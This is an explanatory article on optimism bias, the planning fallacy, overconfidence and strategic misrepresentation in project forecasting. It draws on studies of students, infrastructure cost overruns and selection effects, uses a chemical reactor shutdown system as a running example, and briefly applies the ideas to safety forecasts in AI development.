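# Optimism bias and the planning fallacy in safety-critical engineering and AI development

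## What are optimism bias, the planning fallacy and strategic misrepresentation?

Optimism bias is a sincere, systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. The planning fallacy is the closely related tendency to believe that a project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have overrun. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understating of costs, time or risk, or overstating of benefits, to get a project approved or keep it going. The resulting forecast can look identical to a sincere but optimistic one. Psychologists and planning scholars developed these ideas mainly by studying schedules and budgets. Safety-critical engineering, where a failure can kill people, also involves forecasting the probability that something goes wrong.

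### A worked example

Suppose a team is building a shutdown system that automatically cuts a chemical reactor's heating if the temperature rises out of control. The team tells management it expects the system to be ready in 14 months and to fail once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). The company's twenty previous systems of this kind took 20 months on average, and eighteen took between 14 and 26 months. Seventeen finished later than planned. Together they have failed three times in about 3,000 demands.

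The team reached fourteen months by adding four months for design, six for construction and four for testing. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project itself. The outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The twenty earlier systems are the reference class, the set of past cases with which the team could compare its own. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, which was 85 per cent for finishing late and one in 1,000 for failing on demand.

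A fourteen-month forecast can reflect optimism bias, the planning fallacy or strategic misrepresentation, and the board sees the same number in each case. If the engineers honestly believe the forecast and teams like theirs regularly underestimate, they show optimism bias. Establishing this takes a run of errors in the same direction, because any one project can have bad luck. If the project leader remembers the seventeen late systems and still believes in fourteen months, she commits the planning fallacy. If she privately expects twenty months but writes fourteen because the board will not fund anything longer than fifteen, that is strategic misrepresentation.

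Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, quotes the architect Jean Nouvel on strategic misrepresentation in France. Nouvel says that in three cases out of four, the announced budget has no technical basis. It is a politically acceptable sum, and the real price comes out later. Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation need different remedies. Showing sincere optimists the record of past projects may help, but people who deliberately understate a budget probably know that record already. How much of the usual overrun comes from each cause is disputed.

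### Where the planning fallacy comes from

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the Pentagon's research agency, introduced the planning fallacy as an error in estimating time. Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have often missed their own schedules. They cited a similar bias in engineers' estimates of how long power station repairs would take. They accepted that wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but noted that the error also occurs when people are penalized for low estimates. Later experiments, beginning with those in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), support the basic finding.

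Their explanation was the inside view, which they then called the internal approach. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses each, even though the chance that at least one occurs can be high. If ten independent problems each have a 5 per cent chance of delaying the shutdown system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty problems, it is 64 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding a margin for slippage rarely corrects the forecast, because planners start from the original figure and stay too close to it.

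The outside view avoids this sum. Forecasters don't have to predict what will go wrong, because the time earlier projects took already includes the delays from their problems. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that the wording of a question can determine which view a forecaster takes. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop breaks it into components, but is more likely to think of other products and their overruns when asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget.

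In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes making this error himself. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet Fox's own estimate, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book was completed eight years later.

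The episode is a good illustration but poor evidence, because Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke and Fox was working from memory. It does show that a person can know the base rate and not connect it with the forecast he is making. People who think their project is unique have even less reason to make the connection, and *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, an article on risk taking in organisations, describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat problems as unique.

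Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report that people are more prone to underestimate a task's completion date than the hours they will spend working on it. The shutdown team may be roughly right that testing takes four months of work, but its estimate leaves out the six weeks when the test rig is busy with another project.

### From time to cost, benefit and risk

In 2003 Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo broadened the term. According to Flyvbjerg, they defined the planning fallacy as the tendency to underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of planned actions and to overestimate the benefits. This definition is so much broader than the original that Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed a separate name for it, the "planning fallacy writ large".

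The broad version can be tested. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners typically underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. He called this the Hiding Hand. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) tested the idea on 2,062 capital investment projects and found the pattern in about one fifth of them. Flyvbjerg's critic Lavagnon Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory and got nearly the opposite result, finding the planning fallacy writ large in only 3 per cent. Flyvbjerg's reply is convincing on method, because Ika relied on the recollections of people with a stake in the projects and counted four of the seven points on his rating scale as success, so random answers would have favoured success.

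The extension to risk matters most for safety, but it has the least support in this literature. Measured costs and benefits do not show whether anyone misjudged the probability of an accident. The argument for including risk is that the same mechanism should apply, so an engineer who imagines how a system will work and considers each possible fault separately can be expected to underestimate the chance that at least one occurs. This is plausible, but it still needs its own evidence.

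The wider usage also makes the planning fallacy hard to tell apart from optimism bias, because it covers any overly optimistic estimate. The planning fallacy is distinct in that people fail to use knowledge they already have. Wiese and colleagues keep that element in their definition, in which people underestimate the time a task will take although they realise that similar tasks have taken longer. So a team with no record of similar tasks to consult can be optimistic without committing the fallacy.

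### Optimism and overconfidence

Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. It differs from optimism, which makes the centre of a forecast too favourable, because a forecast can be centred correctly and still be too precise.

Suppose completion times for systems like the earlier shutdown system follow a bell curve centred on 20 months, with nine in ten between 14 and 26. Each forecaster below gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time.

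| Forecast | Best guess | Stated 90% range | Projects that land inside it | Where the misses fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 20 months | 14–26 | 90% | Early and late equally |
| Optimistic | 14 months | 8–20 | 50% | Almost all late |
| Overconfident | 20 months | 18–22 | 42% | Early and late equally |
| Both | 14 months | 12–16 | 12% | Almost all late |

The direction of the misses distinguishes optimism from overconfidence, but the share of misses alone does not, since the optimistic forecaster and the overconfident one miss about equally often. To correct the error, the optimistic forecaster has to move the whole range later, while the overconfident one has to widen it. A team that insisted on 26 to 30 months would be both pessimistic and overconfident.

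Researchers use the term "overconfidence" inconsistently. Flyvbjerg classes it as a type of optimism, while a reference entry titled *Overconfidence* states that the two are not synonymous. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found researchers using the word for three things: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They call the third overprecision, which is the sense the table illustrates.

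There is a strong case for distinguishing overprecision from optimism, because overprecision appears even when people have no reason to prefer one answer to another. Kahneman and Tversky asked people for ranges that should contain the air distance between two cities 98 per cent of the time, so the true distance should have fallen outside only 2 per cent of them. It fell outside 28 per cent of the ranges for New Delhi and Peking, and 15 per cent for London and Tel Aviv, which are about as far apart but were better known to the respondents. Expertise does not reliably prevent overprecision. In a study that Flyvbjerg describes, finance chiefs of large US companies gave 80 per cent ranges for the next year's stock market return, and 67 per cent of the actual returns fell outside them.

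Optimism is less consistent than overprecision. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated how long short, easy tasks would take and how likely they were to face rare dangers, such as injury in a terrorist attack. Overprecision was stronger or weaker depending on how researchers asked the question, but it did not reverse.

The table separates optimism from overconfidence, but the two overlap when a team estimates the probability of a single kind of failure. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and the team states one in 10,000, the figure is optimistic because it is too favourable and overconfident because it is too close to zero. Moore and Healy describe the same problem in quiz experiments where people state how sure they are of an answer. If the team gave a range for the failure rate, say from one in 20,000 to one in 500, a reviewer could at least question its centre and width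 separately.

### Why errors about risk outlast errors about schedule

In the fifteenth month, everyone at the chemical company can see that the shutdown system is not ready, that the forecast was wrong, and how late the system is so far. The failure estimate is harder to check. Suppose the reactor makes ten demands a year on the system, and the system fails on one in 1,000 demands, ten times the rate the team claimed. The chance of a decade without a failure is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the team had been right, it would have been about 99 per cent. A decade without a failure is likely at either rate, so it does little to show which is correct, though it will feel like confirmation to the people who run the plant.

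To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure at the true rate, the company would need about 3,000 demands. One reactor would take 300 years to supply them, and twenty reactors with the same system would take fifteen. Pooled records are therefore valuable, and a new type of system, which has none, is hard to judge. Tests can add demands more easily, but only under conditions that somebody thought to test. A failure in the first decade would be informative, since it is almost ten times as likely if the team was wrong, but it may also be the accident itself. An organisation can also learn from near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not, only if it records them as warnings.

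Frequent feedback seems to help forecasters. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature missed almost exactly as often as they should. They thought forecasters learned the frequencies because similar conditions recur and an outcome follows every forecast. They were interpreting other researchers' data and did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern. They added that few forecasting tasks offer the same chance to learn.

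People get some feedback on their schedule estimates and still get them wrong, so feedback alone is not enough to make estimates accurate. Estimates of failure probability get little feedback, so they are even harder to correct. This does not prove that engineers underestimate risk, because missing feedback preserves errors in either direction. A team that overestimated a danger, installed an expensive safeguard and then saw no accident would not discover its mistake. Only records of actual failures can show whether engineers tend to underestimate or overestimate risk.

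### Where such estimates enter safety work

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, usually with a judgment of how severe and likely each one is and what will control it. The one-in-10,000 figure might first appear there. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may rest on the same figure and on claims about maintenance, training and operator behavior.

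Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have procedures that serve similar purposes. An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A reassuring result supports a forecast of how the model will behave in use, but that forecast can be too hopeful or too certain even if the test was sound. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards are required at each level of model capability. It depends on both estimates the reactor team had to give, because the safeguards must be ready by the time the capability arrives and they must work.

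## Why do people underestimate their own tasks even when they know their record?

Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to the inside view, in which planners study the case at hand, neglect how earlier projects turned out and fail to add up many small chances of delay. They suspected that people who know a case in detail, or are intensely involved in it, are more likely to overlook the relevance of past outcomes. They also likened errors of intuition to visual illusions, which still look convincing to people who know about them. If they were right, the leader of the shutdown project can remember seventeen late systems and still believe the fourteen-month estimate, because remembering them does not make the plan look less sound.

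### How small chances of delay add up

If a schedule has twenty independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to finish on time, the chance that they all do is only about 36 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each step would need to be about 99.5 per cent likely to finish on time, and people find it hard to tell 95 per cent from 99.5 per cent by feel.

The steps in a real project are rarely independent. If one overworked test engineer causes most of the delays, the chance of finishing without any is higher than 36 per cent, but the delays tend to occur together.

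The usual remedy is to add a margin. If each late step in the example delays the project by a month, a one-month margin raises the chance of finishing on time to 74 per cent, and a two-month margin raises it to 92 per cent. A team could calculate this, but in practice the original date usually acts as an anchor, a first number that later estimates stay too close to. A team that starts from fourteen months might add two and feel cautious, even though its own record suggests the project will take twenty months.

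Warning people about anchors may not help much. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists a 2021 replication attempt that found evidence against warnings changing how far people adjust from a number they produced themselves. It also lists a 2024 attempt that found anchoring itself robust. Engineers' ranges can stay too close to the plan as well. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) reports that in the power station study Kahneman and Tversky cited, even the cautious end of the engineers' 95 per cent ranges was too optimistic.

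### Five studies of students

Kahneman and Tversky's account drew on everyday observation and other people's data. Buehler and colleagues tested it on students in five studies.

| Study | Who forecast what | Average forecast (days) | Average outcome (days) | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 students, an honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 101 students, a school project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
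| 2 | The same students, a personal project | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| 3 | 78 students, a school project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| 4 | 41 students, a computer tutorial, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| 4 | 42 students, same task, recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% |
| 4 | 40 students, same task, applying past work to the forecast | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 123 observers, forecasting for the unprompted students in Study 4 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68.3% |

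The averages for the first three studies understate the error because they leave out people who had not finished when the researchers stopped checking. Four of the 37 thesis students had still not finished two semesters later.

In Study 1, an interviewer telephoned the students in the final semester of their thesis course, and the course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. The students gave a best guess of when they would finish and a second date assuming "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". The worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days. The students took a week longer than that on average, though a gap of that size could be chance. Fewer than half had finished by their worst-case date.

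The forecasts were still informative, because students who named later dates generally finished later. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Multiplying every forecast by about 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing the correlation, but knowing that number would have required a record of past forecasts.

Study 2 makes it unlikely that the students quoted early dates to look good or stated hopes rather than expectations. Half of them knew that the researchers would compare their forecasts with the outcomes, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74 per cent certain of finishing their school projects by the date they gave, about double the share they actually finished by then, and 70 per cent certain for their personal projects.

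External deadlines mattered far more than the students allowed for. On average, the 62 students whose school project had a deadline had 12.9 days until it was due, expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. The deadlines had a correlation of 0.82 with when students finished, but only 0.23 with when they expected to finish. In Study 3, where students wrote down the deadline before forecasting, their forecasts also followed it closely but were still too early.

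Study 3 comes closest to direct evidence of the inside view. Students thought aloud into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a project. Plans for the current project made up 71 per cent of what they said, past experience 7 per cent and possible obstacles 3 per cent. Most of the past experience they mentioned involved projects that had gone well. Students who met their forecasts mentioned the past about as rarely as those who missed them, but the mentions were too few to show much about whether considering the past would have helped.

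### Why past delays seem irrelevant

Buehler and colleagues gave the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on a visit from the in-laws, and so expects to finish everything on a weekend when they are away. The explanation may be true, but it is a mistake to conclude that nothing else will get in the way.

To see whether people reason like this, the researchers asked the students in Study 3 to explain a time when they had missed their own forecast and a time when a friend had missed theirs. Raters scored the reasons on seven-point scales. They rated the students' reasons for their own lateness as more temporary (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the project (4.2 against 3.6) than the reasons for their friends' lateness. In Study 4, students who finished late also rated their own reasons as more temporary and more specific than students who finished on time did.

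Neither comparison is conclusive. Students in Study 3 chose which failure to describe and may have picked an odd one, and those who ran late in Study 4 may really have had an unusual week. But the pattern is easy to recognise in engineering. A supplier went bankrupt during one shutdown project, a strike held up another and a regulator asked for a redesign of a third. None of these is likely to happen again, so reviewing the causes of past delays can reassure a team even when its completion dates should worry it.

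### The instruction that removed the bias

Study 4 tested whether students would use their record if reminded of it. They had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. One group forecast when they would finish. A second group first described how long before deadlines they usually finished, about a day, and read a reminder to keep this in mind. Their forecasts were no later than the first group's.

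A third group answered the same questions about the past. They then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, in which they finished on that date. The forecasts they made afterwards were, on average, almost exactly right.

The individual forecasts, though, were no more accurate. The typical forecast missed by 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 days in the first. The instruction had made enough people too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic. That helps a company planning twenty projects, because the errors roughly cancel out in the total, but it is much less useful to a board deciding when one particular reactor can start.

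Why the instruction worked is also unclear. The forecasts in the third group did not follow the students' own usual finishing times, and writing any story in which the work went more slowly might have had the same effect. Copying the record would not have helped either, because the students remembered finishing about a day before deadlines but finished this task roughly three days before the one-week deadline and five days before the two-week one. Their memories may have been wrong, or the tutorial may have been unlike their usual assignments.

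Later work supports the idea that people can know their record without using it. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) ran two studies with 322 participants, who reported finishing projects slightly later on average than they had predicted, but knowing this did not make their next forecast less optimistic. Four more studies, with 1,425 participants, tested a structured comparison with past projects, the kind of correction Kahneman and Tversky had set out in five steps. The comparison reduced the bias in three of the four.

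Prompting people to think about what might go wrong has a weaker record. Wiese and colleagues cite one study in which it lengthened forecasts and several in which it did not, and suggest that people who want to finish soon dismiss potential obstacles. Asking for a more detailed plan can even make forecasts more optimistic. In a 2004 study, students overcame the planning fallacy after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure to replicate that result. It is a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures, so it casts doubt on the 2004 result without refuting it.

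### Why observers erred the other way

For Study 5, Buehler and colleagues matched each of the 41 unprompted students from Study 4 with three observers. All three saw the student's deadline and forecast. One also saw the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, another saw the student's account of past finishing times, and the third saw both.

The observers overestimated the time needed by 1.7 days on average, while the students had underestimated it by 1.3. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2.4 per cent of the students, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Access to the record explains only part of the difference, because observers who saw only the student's plans still forecast 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the two groups also differed because the students were working out how to finish,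 while the observers were judging whether to believe the students' forecasts.

This gives some support to asking an outsider for a second forecast, although the observers were no more accurate than the students. They relied on the students' reported habits and so overestimated how long this task would take. Relying on past habits should help when a task runs as late as earlier ones did.

### Short tasks and long experience

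People sometimes overestimate how long a task will take. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reproduces part of a review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie that includes such cases. Students overestimated the time to buy a stamp, which took 0.7 minutes, by 174 per cent. Pianists overestimated the playing time of a recently learned piece by 48 per cent, but underestimated that of pieces they knew extremely well by 19 per cent. So practice can turn an overestimate into an underestimate, rather than simply making people more realistic.

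On longer tasks, organised people show the bias too. Buehler, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, notes that conscientious people often finish well before procrastinators, but both groups typically underestimate how long they will take.

### Paying for speed and paying for accuracy

In an origami experiment that Brunnermeier and colleagues reproduce, a reward for speed shortened people's forecasts by a third but did not make them fold faster. Half the participants could earn up to $4 for folding quickly, while the others received a flat $3. Those offered the reward predicted they would take 6.7 minutes and the others predicted 10.1, but both groups took 9.8.

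Taxpayers showed a similar pattern. Those expecting a refund typically planned to file 27.6 days before the deadline but filed 15.2 days before it. Those not expecting one typically planned on 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before. Here the people with money at stake did file earlier than the others, but by only 2.3 days instead of the 10.7 their plans implied. This comparison is weaker because the refunds were not randomly assigned.

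Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that people underestimate their tasks because optimism is pleasant. A person who believes that little work remains enjoys the present more, but leaves too much for later. Suppose a task has two halves of 30 hours each, and the worker learns the true size of the second half only on reaching it. The more unevenly her work is spread, the more unpleasant she finds it. With accurate beliefs, she works 30 hours in each period. In the simplest version of their model, however, her well-being is highest if she believes the second half will take only 10 hours. She then expects 40 hours in all, does 20 now and has 40 left. In the model, rewards for speed increase the optimism, as they did in the origami experiment. Ordinary wishful thinking would have the same effect, so that result does not show that people's beliefs balance present enjoyment against the burden of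 later work.

The model also implies that paying people for accurate forecasts should reduce the bias, but the evidence for this is poor. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite an anagram experiment, but the review they reproduce describes its payments as rewards for speed. MacDonald tested both kinds of reward in two anagram experiments. In the first, paying for accuracy increased the optimistic bias, largely because people paid this way took longer to solve the puzzle. The second did not repeat this result, but people paid for accuracy more often based their forecasts on an average of their past times, while those paid for speed more often discounted their past times and expected to improve. The reward for speed also made people faster in the second experiment, unlike in the origami study.

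Offering the shutdown team a bonus for early delivery is therefore risky even if everyone is honest. The team may forecast an earlier date for the board but finish at about the same time as it would have without the bonus.

### Does talking it over help?

Most projects have a team, and discussion within the team can make forecasts more optimistic, though it might be expected to bring forgotten problems to light. *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002) compared people who discussed a joint task before forecasting with people who thought about it in silence. In the first study, where groups faced an unfamiliar puzzle, participants overestimated the time they would need. In the next two, which offered a reward for finishing, participants underestimated the time, and discussion made their forecasts more optimistic.

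*Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes a related set of studies that followed hundreds of business students through long group projects. Their forecasts again became more optimistic after discussion. The students' notes suggest this was because, in groups, they dwelt on encouraging things such as their own skill or their team-mates' ability. The researchers recommended collecting separate forecasts and combining them.

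Software professionals, by contrast, were less optimistic in groups than alone. Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, had experts with different backgrounds estimate the effort for a project individually and then agree on a figure as a group. The two findings may be compatible. Experts from different specialities can each point out work that the others have missed, whereas students with similar knowledge and a prize for speed have less information to share and more reason to encourage each other. No single experiment has varied both the mix of knowledge and the prize, so this is only a guess.

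### Do people learn less from bad news?

In all these experiments, people know the record but fail to apply it. They may also absorb bad news less readily in the first place. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. The participants then saw the average chance for similar people and later gave a new estimate. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own figure than when it was higher. If this holds generally, people could stay optimistic despite a great deal of experience.

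Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is a statistical artefact. One problem is that the standard method can mistake good news for bad. Suppose a woman with a good alarm believes that the average risk of burglary is 40 per cent and that hers is half that, at 20 per cent. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. The standard method counts this as bad news because 30 is higher than her estimate of 20. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should reduce her estimate to 15 per cent. If she does, the method records her as ignoring bad news. People at above-average risk can produce the reverse mistake, but the errors need not cancel out, and the paper's simulations showed that perfectly rational agents could appear optimistic. Its five experiments found no evidence of optimistic updating.

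Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the asymmetry remained when they classified news by what people had believed about the average, which addresses the burglary example. They also found the asymmetry for pleasant events, after correcting what they saw as flaws in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) then tested events that were neither good nor bad. *Optimism where there is none* reports three preregistered experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance, on 300 people in total. Lopsided updating appeared here too, although there was nothing to be optimistic about, and the results varied between samples and methods of analysis. This is hard to explain by optimism. The results suggest that the standard task cannot show that people treat good and bad news differently, though they don't prove that people treat them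 alike.

Estimates in this task do often move further in one direction than the other, but it is still unclear whether optimism is the cause. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the effect as the reason engineers fail to learn from a near miss. The planning experiments provide stronger evidence because they compare forecasts with actual completion dates.

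## Are rosy forecasts self-deception, deception or a result of selection?

The students in Buehler's experiments had little to gain by naming an early date, so their errors were probably sincere. But a city that gives an honest cost estimate for a new railway may lose the project. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about why large projects overrun, mostly using data on roads and railways, where both the estimate and the final cost are on record. Some blame optimism, some blame lying, and others say that projects change after the first estimate. A fourth explanation is selection bias, which arises when people choose options because their estimates look good. It can produce overruns even if every forecaster is honest and no more likely to guess low than high.

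### The case for deception

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates available when the authorities decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. The average was 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

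Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued, largely by elimination, that forecasters were lying. If poor data or crude methods were to blame, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. Forecasts would also have become more accurate as methods improved, but overruns were about as large at the end of the 70-year period as at the start. Optimism would explain why estimates were usually too low, but they found it implausible that a whole profession could deceive itself for seventy years without learning. They suggested that forecasters had instead learned that low estimates get projects built and rarely lead to penalties for the forecaster.

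Interviews provide more direct evidence. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport projects in the United States, and many said they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts because a local politician wanted it started. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes similar accounts from British interviews. One planner said that planners often know the budget is too low, but that politicians do not want to hear it because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Flyvbjerg also quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why engineers' estimates always came out low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing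 would be built".

People rarely invent admissions like these, so we can safely conclude that some forecasters lie. It is less clear how many do. Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, though he still supposed the practice was "nearly universal". Flyvbjerg and colleagues likewise said they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

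The difference between railways and roads supports their case. American rail projects compete for discretionary grants, while states receive most highway money by formula, so a rail promoter has more to gain from a low estimate. Cost overruns are about twice as large for rail as for roads. Rail forecasts also predict about twice as many passengers as turn up, while road traffic forecasts have no such bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that, in a study of 234 projects, deliberate slanting was given as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25 per cent of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

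Flyvbjerg later argued that any bias in small projects that matter little to top management is likely to come mainly from optimism or other honest errors of judgment. In big, strategically important projects, he argued, it is likely to come mainly from strategic misrepresentation, although optimism is probably present too. This is plausible, but size is a poor test of the cause because big projects are also rarer and take longer. Their planners therefore get less feedback, so sincere optimism should last longer too.

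### The case for self-deception

The weakest step in the argument that forecasters lie is the claim that honest experts would have learned from their mistakes. In a 2003 exchange in the *Harvard Business Review*, Flyvbjerg accused Kahneman and Lovallo of underrating "the deliberate 'cooking' of forecasts". They replied that he assumed people learn from their own and others' mistakes, an assumption open to challenge on several grounds. The student experiments support them, since the students knew their own record and still did not apply it.

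Planners of large infrastructure also have much less opportunity to learn than students do. Ten to fifteen years commonly pass between the start of planning and the opening, so a planner may see only a few outcomes in a career. By the time a project opens, the people who made the estimate may have moved on, and planners can blame the error on events such as a strike or bad ground.

The best evidence for self-deception comes from companies spending their own money. The RAND Corporation studied 44 chemical process plants that used new technology, built for firms such as 3M, Du Pont and Texaco. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that construction cost more than twice the initial estimates, and that managers were still underestimating the cost at every later stage. A year after start-up, about half the plants were producing less than 75 per cent of their intended output. The same companies forecast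 more accurately for conventional plants, which they built more often. Managers had similar incentives in both cases, so lying does not easily explain the difference. Lack of practice explains it more easily, although new technology is also harder for anyone to forecast. Managers inside a company compete for capital too, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that both delusion and deception affected these estimates.

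When asked why forecasts go wrong, forecasters mention deliberate slanting but do not name optimism as a main cause. Their answers are weak evidence of how common optimism is, because people who deceive themselves don't know they are doing it.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg eventually agreed that self-deception and deception both contribute to rosy forecasts, and that deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. The two can also reinforce each other. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg cites, people made to feel powerful underestimated how long a task would take by more than others did. A minister who insists on a project may therefore encourage her staff to make the figures look better, and may also be unusually ready to believe those figures herself.

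### Did the project simply change?

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject the choice between error and lie as a false dichotomy that ignores how clients procure large projects. Love, a construction researcher, puts more weight on the content of the project. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports his view that optimism and misrepresentation alone cannot adequately explain overruns.

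The Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, shows why scope matters. During planning, the project gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, at substantial cost. The result was a different and safer railway, so it may seem unfair to judge the original estimate against the final cost.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had answered this objection in 2002, arguing that promoters often leave out safety and environmental measures that they will have to include later, and then add them gradually. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied to Love in 2018. One of their points, as Eliasson (2024) notes in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, was that the relevant estimate is the one that decision makers had when they decided. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, describes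 the causal chain behind this reply, in which bias leads planners to underestimate the scope, the missing work reappears as changes during construction, and the changes raise the cost. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, answered that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on artefacts of method.

Flyvbjerg's side has the stronger argument for any change that earlier projects also needed, since planners can use the record to budget for it. The reply is less convincing when a client sees a better design halfway through and decides it is worth the money. It also doesn't show whether a planner who left the fences out of an estimate forgot them or hid them.

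### How selection produces overruns

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that lopsided forecast errors do not prove bias of any kind. In their model, every candidate project has a true payoff, X, which nobody knows in advance, and a predicted payoff, Y. The predictions are unbiased, so Y − X averages zero across all candidates. A decision maker is more likely to choose a project if Y is high, and the true payoff is observed only for the projects that go ahead.

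Suppose half of all candidate projects are worth 100 and half are worth 80. Each forecast is equally likely to be 20 too high, exactly right or 20 too low, which gives six equally common combinations of value and error. The decision maker accepts every project whose forecast reaches a threshold.

| Lowest forecast accepted | Share accepted | Average forecast (Y) | Average true payoff (X) | Average of Y − X |
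|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 in 6 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 80 | 5 in 6 | 96 | 92 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 in 6 | 106.7 | 93.3 | 13.3 |
| 120 | 1 in 6 | 120 | 100 | 20 |

The gap must be positive because, among projects with the same true payoff, those with forecasts that are too high are more likely to pass. If the threshold is 100, projects worth 80 pass only if their forecasts were 20 too high, and projects worth 100 fail if their forecasts were 20 too low. The errors of the accepted projects therefore average more than zero. A higher threshold increases the gap because a project then needs a larger overestimate to reach it. Choosing by forecast is still worthwhile, since a higher threshold also raises the average true payoff of the accepted projects.

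Eliasson and Fosgerau state these results a little too generally. The gap must be positive if the errors average zero at every level of true payoff, as they do in the table, but not if they only average zero over all candidates. A forecaster who moved every estimate towards the average of similar projects, by the right amount, could meet that weaker condition and produce no gap. A very strict threshold can also reduce the gap if a few projects are so much better than the rest that they pass on merit. Even so, Flyvbjerg cannot infer dishonesty or optimism from the overruns alone, because ordinary unbiased estimates can produce them.

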